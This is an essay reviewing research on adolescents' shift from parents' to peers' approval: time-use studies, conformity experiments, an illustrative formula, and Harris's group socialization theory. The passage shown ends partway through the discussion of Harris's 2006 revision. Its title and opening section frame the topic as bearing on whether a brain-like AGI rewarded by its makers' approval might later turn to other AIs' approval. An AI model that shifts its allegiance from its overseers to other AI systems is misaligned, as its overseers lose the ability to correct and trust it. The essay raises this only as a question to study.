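# The shift from parents' to peers' approval in adolescence, and whether a brain-like AGI would make it too

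## What it means for someone's approval to count

Adolescence is the period between puberty, when hormones start to turn a child's body into an adult one, and a settled adult role. *Susceptibility to prosocial and antisocial influence in adolescence* puts it at roughly ages 10 to 24. During those years young people spend more of their time with peers, meaning others of about their own age. Peers' opinions also come to have more influence on what they do, and on some matters more than parents' opinions have. This is part of social reorientation, a wider change in which a child who attended mainly to caregivers starts to attend more to people outside the family. How far parents ever shaped the child's public behaviour is disputed. Judith Rich Harris argued in her group socialization theory that the peer group does this instead. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence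 that would learn by the same broad principles as the human brain. The adolescent shift bears on whether such a system, if rewarded by its makers' approval, would later turn to the approval of other AIs.

Suppose two sisters are 10 and 15. Each has four close friends who are dyeing a streak of their hair blue and would quite like her to do it too. The parents say they think blue hair looks a bit silly, but they leave the decision to the girls. The 10-year-old drops the idea, while the 15-year-old buys the dye.

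The blue dye in the bathroom has several possible explanations. The most obvious is that the older girl cares more what her friends think of her. She may also just see them more, feel closer to them, or think they know more about hair than her parents do. Only the first explanation concerns approval, meaning another person's positive feeling about oneself or one's act, as one perceives or imagines it.

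### Time, closeness, influence and approval

Time is the easiest to measure. Larson (1996), in *Changes in Adolescents Daily Interactions With Their Families*, collected reports from 220 White working- and middle-class young people, from 5th to 12th grade, at 16,477 random moments. The share of waking hours they spent with family fell from 35% to 14%, but the time they spent talking with their parents, and the time they spent alone with them, held steady. Lam, McHale and Crouter (2012), in *Parent-Child Shared Time From Middle Childhood to Late Adolescence*, studied 188 White families. Time with a parent when other people were present declined across adolescence, while one-to-one time peaked in early adolescence with mothers and in middle adolescence with fathers. So a teenager can lose more than half of her family time and still hear her parents' opinions of her just as often. The lost hours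 don't all go to friends either, since time alone also grows, as Growing Up in Australia's *Who do adolescents spend their time with?* points out.

Feeling close to someone is different from wanting their approval. Adolescents become more likely to turn to friends and romantic partners for support, according to *The future is present in the past*, a meta-analysis (a pooling of many studies), though parents remain a relevant source. But *Adolescents suppress emotional expression more with peers compared to parents* reports the finding in its title, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that friends simply replace parents. People tend to hide their feelings from those whose reaction they are unsure of, and those may well be the people whose good opinion they most want. If so, someone can strongly want the approval of people they don't feel close to.

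Influence causes the most confusion, because a person can follow someone's opinion without caring what that person thinks of her. Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two kinds of influence in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), and psychologists still use their terms. Informational influence means taking what someone else thinks as evidence about the world, as when a person accepts an opponent's belief with no wish to please him. Normative influence means conforming to another person's positive expectations, which bring good feelings when met and alienation when not, and it can lead someone to say things she doesn't believe in order to fit in.

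Their experiment shows how hard it is to separate the two. Students at New York University judged which of three lines matched a fourth, an easy task, while three other supposed participants gave unanimous wrong answers on 24 of the 36 trials. Face to face, students followed the wrong answers 7.08 times on average. When they answered by pressing buttons behind partitions, the average was 5.92. It rose to 12.47 when the experimenters kept the partitions but promised theatre tickets to the most accurate groups. The increase looks like normative influence, because the lines were no harder to see and 7 of the 15 students in that condition spontaneously mentioned a sense of obligation to the others, while none did in the condition with partitions but no group. The 5.92 errors behind partitions are harder to attribute to one kind of influence, partly because, as Deutsch and Gerard admit, some students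 hadn't grasped that their answers were anonymous.

Research on adolescents has the same ambiguity. In *Social Influence on Risk Perception During Adolescence*, people rated how risky various situations were, saw ratings attributed to adults or to teenagers, and rated the situations again. Children and adults moved further toward the adults' ratings, while young adolescents moved further toward the teenagers'. This is a shift in whose opinions influence people, but not necessarily in whose approval they want, since a young adolescent might just think that teenagers know more about the risks teenagers run.

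Two later experiments support the informational reading. Reiter, Moutoussis and colleagues (2021), in *Preference uncertainty accounts for developmental effects on susceptibility to peer influence*, had nearly 800 people aged 14 to 24 choose between a smaller sum today and a larger one later, then learn another person's preferences, then choose again. Younger participants shifted more toward the other person. In the researchers' statistical model, they did so because they were less sure of their own preferences to begin with. The estimate of uncertainty comes from the same task as the shifts, however, which makes a close link between the two less surprising. Ciranka and van den Bos (2025), in *Internal uncertainty impacts social information use in risky choice across adolescence*, reached a compatible result with lotteries. Among 166 people aged 10 to 26, uncertainty about how to decide fell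 with age, and this explained part, but not all, of the age difference in how far they followed someone else's choices. Participants in such a task also never meet the other person, so a wish for approval has little chance to affect their choices.

### A simple model of social pull

It helps to have some bookkeeping. The formula below is an expository device, made up for the purpose, and not an established theory:

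social pull of an act = the sum, over people, of n × w × a

n is how many times a week the person deciding meets someone or imagines their reaction. The approval weight w is how much that someone's approval counts in her choices, and a is how far they approve of the act, from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly for). A positive total pushes her toward the act, and a negative total pushes her away from it.

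For the younger sister, suppose each parent has n = 20, w = 3 and a = −1. Her two parents then contribute 2 × 20 × 3 × (−1) = −120. Each of her four friends has n = 10, w = 2 and a = +1, so together they contribute 4 × 10 × 2 × 1 = +80. The total is −40, so her hair stays brown. The rest of the table gives four ways her sister could differ.

| | Two parents | Four friends | Total pull |
|---|---|---|---|
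| Younger sister | −120 | +80 | −40 |
| Friends' approval weighs more (w from 2 to 4) | −120 | +160 | +40 |
| She meets or imagines friends more (n from 10 to 20) | −120 | +160 | +40 |
| Friends are keener on blue hair (a from +1 to +2) | −120 | +160 | +40 |
| She meets or imagines parents less (n from 20 to 8) | −48 | +80 | +32 |

Doubling any one of the friends' three numbers gives the same result, so someone who sees only the blue hair can't tell which of them changed. When the friends become keener, the weight of each side's approval stays the same. Parents and friends just disagree more, and a disagreement that used to be mild now decides the outcome. In the last row, the parents' n falls in the same proportion as family time in Larson's data, from 35 to 14, and this alone changes the result. That probably overstates the effect of family time, because talk with parents held steady in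 the same data and n includes imagined reactions, such as when a daughter alone at the chemist's imagines what her mother would think.

How much each group's approval counts also depends on the topic. The review *Transitions Into Underage and Problem Drinking* reports that peers come to contribute much more to an adolescent's taste in clothes, music and leisure, while parents keep their influence on religion, morality and education. Other adults' influence varies too. In *Teacher knows best?*, da Silva Pinho, Slagter and colleagues found that both teachers and peers shaped high-school students' intentions to behave helpfully, but that on risk-taking the students followed peers more and resisted teachers. A study of hair dye or party drugs will therefore tend to overstate how much peers matter in general.

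Parts of the formula have precedents in earlier research. In the theory of reasoned action, which Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen developed in the 1970s, researchers ask people how strongly each person important to them thinks they should or shouldn't do something, also on a scale from −3 to +3. They multiply each rating by the respondent's motivation to comply with that person, then add up the products, each of which corresponds to w × a without n. The National Cancer Institute's *Normative Beliefs* describes the procedure. In *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, Latane and Wolf (1981) propose that influence is a multiplicative function of the strength, immediacy and number of the people exerting it, though n counts occasions rather than people.

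These earlier theories also show where the formula is too simple. It counts the fourth friend as much as the first, whereas Latané holds that each additional person adds less than the one before. It leaves out whether the girl likes blue. It also ignores how sure someone is of what others think, which can matter a great deal. In research on condom use that the National Cancer Institute document describes, perceived norms had no discernible correlation with intentions among people who doubted their own reading of others, but a correlation of 0.88 among those who were extremely confident in it.

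Ciranka and van den Bos (2019), in *Social Influence in Adolescent Decision-Making*, deal with that last omission by adding a social term to the ordinary worth of an option:

expected utility = p × V^ρ + ψ

The probability of a reward is p, its size is V, and ρ describes how strongly the person feels differences in size. The social term ψ (psi) raises or lowers the overall value. Social pull would be one ingredient of ψ. According to the paper, ψ may stand for status gained, the value of conforming or reduced uncertainty about what to choose, depending on the experiment, so a single number can combine the two kinds of influence.

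### Learning what approval is worth

A child picks up many of these quantities by reward learning: she does something, notices how good or bad the result is, and adjusts what she expects next time. The textbook rule is

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (reward received − old expectation)

Suppose the older sister expects a reaction worth 2 from her friends, and they shriek with delight, which is worth 6. With a learning rate of 0.25, her expectation rises to 3. A second shriek raises it to 3.75, and the increases get smaller as her expectation approaches the reward.

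*Social learning across adolescence* applies the idea to a soup restaurant. Someone out with new friends notices that they all order vegetarian soup. She infers a norm, and the expected value of vegetarian soup goes up for her because she doesn't want them to disapprove of her order. If she comes back with only the friend who loves bisque, she may order the bisque. The model leaves the rest of the group out of the sum for that meal.

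This kind of learning mostly teaches her about a, how much people approve of different things. It doesn't by itself change how good their approval feels, which is closer to w. A teenager whose brain began to respond more strongly to the same shriek would have a higher w without having learned anything new about her friends. The two changes are hard to tell apart from the outside, which is one reason researchers turned to brain scans.

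### Reading the studies

Most of the relevant scans use functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of nerve cells by a few seconds. Researchers compare the signal between two conditions, such as getting a reward alone and getting it while a friend watches. A typical result is a stronger signal in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to rewards and to signs that a reward is coming. The striatum handles both social and non-social value, as Ciranka and van den Bos point out in their 2019 paper, so the stronger signal could mean that the friend's approval felt rewarding or that the reward itself felt better in company. Inferring a mental process from activity in a region is called reverse inference, and its reliability depends on the experiment's control conditions. Other scans measure tissue instead of activity.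 Reiter and colleagues, for example, estimated myelin, the fatty sheath around nerve fibres.

The design of a study matters as much as the instrument. Comparing the two sisters this week is a small cross-sectional study. They differ in age, but they are also different people with different friends. Following the younger one until she is 15 would be a longitudinal study, which removes that problem but brings others, such as participants getting used to the test. Reiter and colleagues used both designs. Susceptibility was lower in older participants, and it also fell within the same people over about a year and a half. In 55 people whom they tested a third time, it had not fallen significantly after the first six months, which is evidence against practice being the only cause of the decline. Age is also only a rough stand-in for puberty, which begins earlier in some children than in others.

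Longitudinal data can also separate differences between people from changes within them. In *Who plays a more crucial role in adolescent well‐being*, a study of 10- to 18-year-olds, those who talked more with their parents also tended to see more of their friends, so the two don't simply compete. But a short-term change in one did not predict a later change in the other. Even when one change does predict another, that doesn't prove it caused the other, because a third factor may drive both.

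The cross-sectional correlation between age and susceptibility in Reiter and colleagues' data was statistically solid but small, at r = −0.10 on a scale from −1 to +1. The square of r gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with the other, which here is 1%. On that task, between ages 14 and 24, most of what makes one young person easier to sway than another has nothing to do with age.

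Researchers often express a difference between two averages as a standardized effect size, d, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around the average. By rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In *Personality and peer groups in adolescence*, young people's reports of their friends' antisocial behaviour rose from an average of 10.59 points at age 11 to 15.29 at age 17, with standard deviations of 1.98 and 4.26. Dividing the rise of 4.70 by the average of the two standard deviations, 3.12, gives a d of about 1.5. The paper reports 0.75, the result of dividing by their sum instead, which is possibly a slip. Either way, the increase is substantial. But it is an increase in what the friends do, and so in what parents and friends are likely to disagree about. It would show up in a, and w could have stayed the same.

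## How reliance on parents and peers changes with age

If a child's friends break more rules at 17 than at 11, parents have more to object to, regardless of how much the child values those friends' approval. To study how much that approval matters, psychologists have recorded who young people spend the day with, asked them who supports them and how easily friends sway them, posed dilemmas in which parents and friends want different things, and measured how far someone else's opinion shifts theirs. Most of these methods show a change between the ages of 10 and 15. The results differ on when peers have the most influence, and several suggest that adults lose more influence than peers gain.

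### Time and support

In experience sampling, participants carry a pager or phone, and whenever it signals, they write down what they are doing, who they are with and how they feel. Larson and colleagues measured the fall in family time using about 75 such reports per person. For a child awake 16 hours a day, time with family would fall from about 5.6 hours to 2.2.

Larson and Richards (1991), in *Daily Companionship in Late Childhood and Early Adolescence*, found that time alone replaced family time for boys between fifth and ninth grade, roughly ages 10 to 15, while girls spent more time both alone and with friends. Mood with friends improved over those years, while mood with family got worse between fifth and seventh grade and, in boys, improved again by ninth. So a boy of 14 may see no more of his friends than he did at 10 and still enjoy their company more. In the social pull formula,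 n is unchanged and something closer to w has gone up. Enjoyment is only a loose guide to w, though, because friends can be better company at 14 for many reasons besides approval.

Both studies also predate smartphones. This measure counts a girl who messages four friends during dinner with her parents as being with her family, even though her friends' n is much higher than her answer suggests.

Furman and Buhrmester (1992), in *Age and Sex Differences in Perceptions of Networks of Personal Relationships*, surveyed 549 mostly White, middle- to upper-middle-class young people in four groups, with average ages of about 9, 12, 15 and 19. Participants rated their relationships from 1 to 5 on seven kinds of support, including companionship, practical help, affection and intimacy. The researchers combined the seven ratings into one score.

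| Average support rating | 4th grade | 7th grade | 10th grade | College |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother, rated by girls | 3.90 | 3.48 | 3.43 | 3.61 |
| Mother, rated by boys | 3.91 | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.26 |
| Closest same-sex friend | 3.41 | 3.61 | 3.57 | 3.37 |
| Romantic partner | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.19 | 3.50 |

Friends' scores match parents' in seventh grade and exceed them in tenth, mostly because parents' scores fall. Between fourth and seventh grade, the average for mothers falls by 0.39 and the average for friends rises by 0.20, so the mothers' decline accounts for about two-thirds of the change in the gap between them. The average for fathers falls by 0.50 over the same interval. Friends' scores don't rise further after seventh grade, but they are higher than parents' in tenth because parents' scores have stayed low.

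The gain for friends is also narrower than it looks from the combined score. Seventh and tenth graders reported more intimacy and affection with their closest friend than fourth graders did, but Furman and Buhrmester found no such difference in the other five kinds of support. One of those five, how much the friend makes the young person feel valued, is the closest of the seven to approval. The question measures how much of this support a friend provides, so the desire for friends' approval could still grow with age. For example, a girl can get as much praise from her best friend at 9 as at 15 but care about it far more at 15.

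Parents still rated highly after this drop. In tenth grade only friends scored higher, and college women rated their mothers as highly as their friends and partners, although almost all the students lived away from home. Child Trends (2004), a brief on American survey data, describes a similar pattern, in which the share of teenagers with positive feelings about their parents falls modestly between ages 12 and 14 and then levels out.

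Close friends are only part of an adolescent's peer group. Furman and Buhrmester report other research in which seventh and eighth graders saw their wider peer group as less supportive and more quarrelsome than fifth and sixth graders did. They suggest that young people may be competing for status in the wider group at the same time as close friends become a refuge from it. If so, a questionnaire about support will miss much of the effect of peers' approval, because the classmates whose approval is hardest to get may offer no support at all.

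### What young people expect they would do

Another method is to describe a situation, such as friends wanting to sneak into a cinema, and ask whether the young person would join in or refuse. Thomas Berndt's 1979 study used this method and is a main source of the familiar curve in which conformity to peers rises, peaks and falls. The encyclopedia entry *Peer Influence* reports that Berndt found third graders, who are 8 or 9, were influenced more by their parents than by their peers. By sixth grade, peer influence had risen sharply, but it seldom conflicted with parents' influence because the two applied in different situations. In ninth grade, at 14 or 15, conformity to peers peaked, and parents' and peers' influences were strongly opposed. Brown and colleagues (1993) cite the same study as evidence that reliance on parents' opinions and advice declines.

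The ninth-grade collision could come from a change in a while w stays the same. There is some evidence that the curve depends on what the friends want. Steinberg and Monahan noted in *Age Differences in Resistance to Peer Influence* (2007) that the rise and fall in Berndt's results appeared consistently only for antisocial acts such as cheating, stealing and trespassing. In one of Berndt's two studies, conformity to friends who urged something helpful did not differ with age.

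They also doubt that answers to dilemmas measure susceptibility. A boy who has already sneaked into the cinema may report what he did last time, so the answers from his age group would partly reflect how common the act is at that age. Teenagers may also enjoy telling a researcher that they'd break the rules, while 9-year-olds may prefer to sound well behaved.

Steinberg and Monahan's own questionnaire has ten pairs of statements, none of them about a particular misdeed. One pair contrasts people who go along with their friends to keep them happy with people who refuse even though it will make their friends unhappy. Respondents pick the description that fits them better and say whether it is really true or sort of true of them. This gives a score from 1 to 4, with higher scores meaning more resistance to peer influence. Steinberg and Monahan pooled the answers of 3,676 people aged 10 to 30,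 more than half of whom came from samples of young people who had been arrested.

Average resistance to peer influence was 2.84 at ages 10 and 11, 2.91 at 14, 3.23 at 18 and 3.32 from 23 on. The rise between 14 and 18 was 0.32 points, an effect size (d) of about 0.6. There were no reliable differences before 14 or after 18. The sample included 1,354 serious offenders, who were 14 to 18 at the start and were followed for three years. Their resistance also grew, though the growth slowed in their late teens.

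If susceptibility is just the opposite of resistance, it doesn't peak at 14 on this measure. 10-year-olds report going along with their friends about as readily as 14-year-olds do, and this readiness declines only after 14.

It is unclear how much this has to do with approval. Among the serious offenders, resistance correlated at only −0.14 with the statement "I worry what others think of me", so the two share about 2% of their variation. The scores also poorly predicted what people do under pressure. When researchers told one group of young people that their friends would advise against their choice in a legal decision, such as whether to confess to the police, low scorers were barely more likely to change their minds (r = −0.08, short of the usual threshold for significance). The questionnaire perhaps measures how independent people think they are, which is quite different from w.

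### How far an opinion moves a rating

The risk-rating experiment in *Social Influence on Risk Perception During Adolescence* yields a weight directly. Its 563 participants, visitors to the Science Museum in London, rated acts such as crossing the street on a red light from 0 to 10, before and after seeing the supposed ratings of adults or teenagers, which a computer had in fact generated at random. The share of the gap that a person closes is

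opinion weight = (second rating − first rating) ÷ (rating seen − first rating)

Someone who first says 4, sees an 8 and moves to 5 has given the other rating a weight of 0.25, while staying at 4 would mean a weight of 0. The average weight across both sources fell from 0.33 at ages 8 to 11 to 0.27 at 12 to 14, 0.18 at 15 to 18, 0.12 at 19 to 25 and 0.07 from 26 on. The coefficients of the published statistical model also allow a separate estimate for each source, accurate to about 0.02.

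| Age | Weight of adults' ratings | Weight of teenagers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 8–11 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 12–14 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 15–18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 19–25 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 26–59 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

A 13-year-old who rates cycling without a helmet at 4 and then sees a rating of 8 would, on average, change their rating to about 5.2 if the 8 came from teenagers and about 5.0 if it came from adults. Teenagers' ratings had more influence than adults' in this sample, but the difference was less than a fifth of a point on a ten-point scale.

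As with support, the reversal comes from a drop in adults' influence. Between the first two age groups, the weight of adults' ratings falls by 0.11, while the weight of teenagers' ratings hardly changes. Peer influence may still have grown, because the experiment had no ratings from 9-year-olds, and a 9-year-old sees teenagers as big kids rather than peers. Other people's opinions in general lose weight with age, but a teenager's opinion may gain some when the person hearing it becomes a teenager too. These two effects could cancel, leaving the weight of teenagers' ratings about the same.

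The table measures how much weight participants gave to other people's opinions, although the researchers speculate that the young adolescents followed teenagers because they wanted acceptance. All the supposed raters were strangers, and an unfamiliar adult's view of helmets may lose influence years before a mother's does.

Two later experiments did not clearly reproduce this reversal. Knoll, Leung and colleagues (2017), in *Age-related differences in social influence on risk perception*, repeated the experiment with 590 new museum visitors. The influence of other people's ratings again declined from childhood to mid-adolescence. The 12- to 14-year-olds were again influenced slightly more by teenagers than by adults, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.5), and this time the 8- to 11-year-olds leaned the same way. In *Neural correlates of social influence on risk perception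 during development*, a later brain-scanning experiment with the same kind of task, girls aged 12 to 14 moved further toward adults' ratings than toward teenagers', as adult women did.

In the 2017 experiment, the children's extra responsiveness to teenagers appeared when the teenagers rated an act as more dangerous than the child had, so following them made the child more cautious. This fits badly with the usual worry about bad company. Knoll and colleagues suggest that a warning from teenagers gets more attention because it is surprising, since people expect teenagers to be reckless. That would be informational influence, which doesn't depend on wanting approval.

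### The age of the peak

Studies disagree about the age at which peer influence peaks. *Transitions Into Underage and Problem Drinking* puts the peak at 11 to 13, when American children enter middle school, change classes often and spend more time with each other outside lessons. In Berndt's dilemmas, it comes at 14 or 15. Scores on the resistance questionnaire stay flat from 10 to 14, and in the London experiments influence is highest in the youngest group. In *Susceptibility to prosocial and antisocial influence in adolescence*, the influence of other adolescents' ratings fell between 11 and 18, for both helpful and harmful acts. Boys further along in puberty were less easily influenced than other boys their age, but puberty made no such difference in girls.

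More recent data from Spain look flatter still. *Trajectories of Bystander Behaviors in Bullying during Secondary Education* covers 994 pupils from 7th to 10th grade and sorts them into three groups by how they behave when others are bullied. Their average conformity to peer pressure, weighted by group size, barely changed, going from 1.53 to 1.47. It rose only among the 67 pupils who increasingly sided with the bullies, from 1.61 to 1.99. A small minority can thus show the surge that textbooks describe while the overall average stays about the same.

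Some of the disagreement disappears when we separate how much other people's opinions sway young people, how much of that influence comes from peers, and what those peers want. The overall influence seems to fall steadily from childhood, but the peers' share may follow a different course. In the table of rating weights, teenagers account for 45% of the combined weight of the two sources at ages 8 to 11, 54% at 12 to 14 and 47% at 15 to 18. Their share therefore peaks in early adolescence, though this peak depends on the reversal that later experiments failed to confirm. What friends want also changes with age. A 15-year-old may resist her friends better than she did at 12 and still get into more trouble, because her friends now want to do worse things than ring doorbells.

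None of these quantities is the approval weight. An interview study by O'Brien and Bierman (1988), which Knoll and colleagues cite, comes closest to measuring it. The study found that peers' opinions of them affected the self-worth of adolescents aged 13 to 17 more than that of children aged 10 to 12. This is self-report, and it compares two broad age bands. If the finding is right, young people become less suggestible during the same years that they become more concerned with what their friends think of them. A decline in an experiment with anonymous raters and a rise in an interview about self-worth would then both be correct.

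Results also depend on which peers a study covers. *An Experimental Study on the Influence of Friends and Popular Peers* reviews the small literature on this, which has mixed findings. In one study, the influence of popular classmates did not change between 11 and 18. In others, it was absent in early adolescence and appeared in mid-adolescence. Another study found that adolescents would rather learn about their friends' attitudes to risk than those of non-friends, and that this preference grew with age. Average peer influence could therefore stay level while the influence of one kind of peer replaces that of another.

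Parents' influence probably falls in early adolescence, when children rate their parents as less supportive, side with them less often in dilemmas and give adults' opinions less weight. It is less clear that peers' influence takes over. *The Relative Roles of Peer and Parent Predictors in Minor Adolescent Delinquency* found that delinquent friends and the quality of the relationship with parents both predicted minor offences in early adolescence, and that neither did in middle adolescence. These are only correlations, but if peers were simply replacing parents, their role in such offences should have grown as the parents' role shrank.

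### What the choice is about

These averages hide the fact that whom adolescents follow depends on the kind of choice. In *Adolescent Choices and Parent-Peer Cross-Pressures*, Brittain (1963) gave adolescent girls hypothetical dilemmas in which parents and peers expected different things. The girls tended to follow their peers on some kinds of choice and their parents on others. Later research found that adolescents tend to follow peers on matters of taste and parents on morals and schooling. *Social Influence on Risk Perception During Adolescence* notes that they also rely on parental advice, particularly when a decision affects their future.

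Expertise explains part of this division. Friends know what people are wearing this term, and parents are more likely to know how a student loan works. If adolescents rely on whoever knows more about a topic, the division would shift as soon as one side turned out to be badly informed.

The developmental psychologist Judith Smetana has a different explanation, based on who has the right to decide. She draws on social domain theory, which holds that children sort questions into four kinds. Moral questions are about harm and fairness, conventional ones are about manners and household order, and prudential ones are about one's own safety and health. Personal questions cover the rest, such as hairstyles, music, choice of friends and the state of one's bedroom. Adolescents still accept that parents may set moral and conventional rules, but they come to see more and more questions as personal,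 and sooner than their parents do. The same act can fit two categories, so a mother may see a messy bedroom as a matter of household order while her son sees it as his own business.

Other evidence fits this fairly well. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 6 Summary*, from a textbook on development, states that adolescents accept parents' right to set rules for the family's social and moral order, even as conflict over autonomy increases. Furman and Buhrmester found that young people felt they had less power relative to their parents in tenth grade than in fourth. Yet researchers who watch families make decisions find that adolescents have more say than younger children. Furman and Buhrmester suggest that adolescents' wish to decide for themselves grows faster than their parents' willingness to let them, so a 15-year-old with more freedom than ever can feel more restricted.

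The two explanations predict different things when parents know more about a matter but the adolescent considers it her own decision, such as whether a jacket is warm enough for January. If expertise matters most, she should listen to her father about the jacket. If jurisdiction matters most, she will ignore his advice and go out cold, and his approval will no longer matter to her on jackets but will matter as much as before on honesty and schoolwork.

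Steinberg and Monahan pass on a suggestion that researchers may best see how strong peer influence really is by studying neutral behaviour, such as dyeing one's hair blue, because the young person's own conscience doesn't affect the choice.

### Outside North America and Western Europe

Almost all of this evidence comes from the United States and Britain. *Developmental Trends in Reaction to Social Pressure from Adults Versus Peers* reports a study in Sweden that gave boys and girls of about 11 to 14 the Moral Dilemmas Test, which pits adult values against friends' wishes. Conformity to adults fell and conformity to peers rose in an almost straight line with age. A comparison with published data from 13 countries showed that the overall level was similar to that in other Western countries.

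Unlike the other methods, the test also varies who the children expect to see their answers. An audience gives a child no new information about what is right or sensible, so if her answers change, the likely reason is that she wants someone's good opinion or fears losing it. Swedish children's answers changed very little with the expected audience, unlike those of children in most of the other countries. Yet their answers still moved from the adults' side to the peers' side between the ages of 11 and 14. At least in Sweden, then, the shift doesn't seem to depend on anyone seeing the answers, although a child who answers in private can still imagine what her friends would think.

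Comparisons between groups within the United States give a hint of how much culture matters. In Steinberg and Monahan's data, the correlation between age and resistance to peers was 0.27 among Hispanic participants, 0.22 among African-American and Asian-American participants and 0.15 among White participants. Resistance rose with age in every group and changed little before 14 or after 18. Steinberg and Monahan also cite research on Latino adolescents, which found that those who were born in the United States or were more acculturated were more susceptible to antisocial peer pressure. Growing up in America may increase peer influence, or families who keep more of their earlier culture may supervise their children more closely.

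Knoll and colleagues cite findings from Hong Kong that having friends who smoke or drink is the strongest predictor of an adolescent's own smoking and drinking. So friends evidently resemble each other there too. But this correlation would also appear if young smokers chose other smokers as friends, and it doesn't show whether a 15-year-old in Hong Kong relies on her parents less than she did at 10.

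## Group socialization theory

Judith Rich Harris (1995), in *Where Is the Child's Environment?*, argued that, within the ordinary range of families, what parents do has no lasting effect on their children's personalities, and that groups of other children start shaping a child's public behaviour at nursery school. Most descriptions of the adolescent shift assume instead that parents shape a child first and peers take over later. Harris wanted to explain why, in twin and adoption studies, growing up in the same home did little to make people alike as adults. She thought that if we left children in their homes, schools and neighbourhoods but switched all the parents around, the children would grow into the same sort of adults. She didn't deny that children love their parents, depend on them and learn useful things from them.

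### How the theory works

The theory starts from the claim that what a child learns in one setting stays tied to that setting until she finds that it works elsewhere. Harris cites experiments in which babies learned to kick one foot to make a mobile move. If the researchers changed the playpen's liner from yellow with green squares to green with yellow squares, six-month-olds gaped at the mobile a day later as if they had never seen it. With the original liner in place, they still kicked up to two weeks after training.

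Older children do something similar with languages. A child of immigrants may speak one language at home and another on the playground, and switch between them without mixing them up. Harris thinks manners, emotions and even self-esteem work this way too, so a child has one set of habits for home and at least one more for everywhere else. The child's inherited temperament stays the same in every setting, which makes her learned habits look more consistent than they are.

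Some evidence supports this. Harris (2000), in *Socialization, Personality Development, and the Child's Environments*, cites an old study in which children's honesty at home, at school and on the playground correlated only weakly. In a more recent study, hostile or bossy behaviour towards parents and towards peers correlated at 0.19, so the two shared less than 4% of their variation. But weak correlations can also come from poor measurement, and observing a child for an afternoon gives only a rough measure of bossiness.

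Habits learned at home may not work elsewhere, so a child needs a way to find out what will. She can't just copy her parents, because every society expects different things of children and adults. A 6-year-old isn't expected to tell adults when to go to bed, for example. Harris's answer comes from the social psychologist John Turner's self-categorization theory. People can see themselves as unique individuals, as members of various groups, or just as human beings, depending on who else is around. An adult feels more like an adult around children, for instance. For a young child the main categories are age and sex, and babies can tell adults from children before their first birthday.

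In a study of dodgeball, the players were girls aged 11 to 13, some of them Hopi, on a reservation in Arizona, and others African-American, at a private school in Chicago. Among themselves they played hard, and many were good at it. When boys joined in, the Hopi girls stood with folded arms and crossed legs, and the Chicago girls chatted and ate snacks. The girls were bigger than the boys on average, but they said they lost because the boys cheated. Harris thinks the girls behaved differently because being a girl suddenly mattered more. It could equally be that they wanted the boys' approval.

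Once a child has put herself in a category, she takes on its norms, which Harris calls assimilation. At first these norms are mostly habits that the majority of the children brought from home. If nearly all her classmates learned to eat with a fork at home, a girl whose family doesn't use forks learns to use one in the cafeteria. In effect, she learns it from her classmates' parents. Harris therefore describes culture as passing from a group of parents to a group of children, rather than from each parent to their own child.

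So peers often pass on what most parents want. Harris quotes a doctor whose parents had suggested a music conservatory. He went into medicine instead because many of his friends wanted to be doctors and his main goal in life was to be like other boys. Someone who met him at 40 might well have attributed his career to ambitious parents.

Groups also exaggerate their differences from other groups, which Harris calls contrast. Suppose the boys in one gang swear 6 times a day on average and the boys in another swear 10 times. If swearing becomes the mark of the second gang, the averages might move to 2 and 14. Boys within each gang have become more alike, while the gap between the gangs has grown from 4 to 12. Harris thinks something like this happens between girls and boys in primary school. She points to hunter-gatherers such as the Efe of central Africa. Their camps have too few children to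 form separate groups of boys and girls, and their behaviour differs less by sex than that of their farming neighbours.

In adolescence, the important contrast is with adults. Teenagers are now as big as adults, but complex societies don't yet count them as adults, so according to Harris they use clothes, hair, slang and rule-breaking to make sure nobody confuses the two. The psychologist Terrie Moffitt had proposed nearly the opposite, that delinquent teenagers want the power and privileges of adulthood. Harris joked in reply that people who really wanted adult status would be doing their laundry or their income tax instead of shoplifting nail polish. This is a weak argument, because a 15-year-old can want to drive and drink without wanting an adult's chores.

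If Harris is right about contrast, the social pull formula must allow an adult's weight, w, to fall below zero on matters that mark the boundary between the age groups. If the two sisters' father came home with a blue streak in his own hair, his obvious approval might put the older sister off.

Children in a group also become different from each other, which Harris calls differentiation. When no other group is around, group membership matters less, and members start comparing themselves with one another. A fourth-grade boy measures himself against other fourth-grade boys and learns that he is slow, funny, or good at sums. The others rank him and give him a role, often with a nickname such as "Professor". Rank tends to reinforce itself, because a confident child wins friends and then has more reason to be confident. Harris predicts that differences in rank and role will permanently affect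 personality if they last long enough, even when the children are identical twins in the same group.

### The 2006 revision

Harris presented the theory to general readers in *The Nurture Assumption* (1998). She later told Workman (2016), in *When life hands you a lemon, just bite in*, that she had done only half the job in that book, because it explained how children become alike but not why they stay so different. In *No Two Alike* (2006), she tried to explain the differences by dividing social development among three mental systems. Each system gathers its own kind of information, and they can push a child toward different behavior.

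| System | What it gathers | What the child does with it | Why the older sister might dye her hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship | Facts about particular people | Treats each person differently | Her best friend would be delighted |
| Socialization | Averages over a social category | Behaves like others in her category | Girls her age have blue streaks |
| Status | Signs of what others think of her | Works out how to compete with rivals | People would notice her in the corridor |

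The relationship system resembles an address book with a page for everyone the child knows. In an example from The New York Times, crying gets milk from Mommy but not from Grandma, so a baby benefits from telling them apart. The socialization system forms a picture of the typical girl or the typical teenager rather than of individuals. The status system's task is the hardest, because it involves learning about the child herself, and the best evidence is what other people think of her.

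*No Two Alike*, quoted in Farnam Street's *Why Are No Two People Alike? (Part 2)*, describes this as trying to read one's own page in everybody else's address book. The child uses clues such as how often people look at her and whether they trust her advice. She combines clues from many people into a picture of how others in general see her. The picture is blurry, partly because people have reasons to hide what they think.

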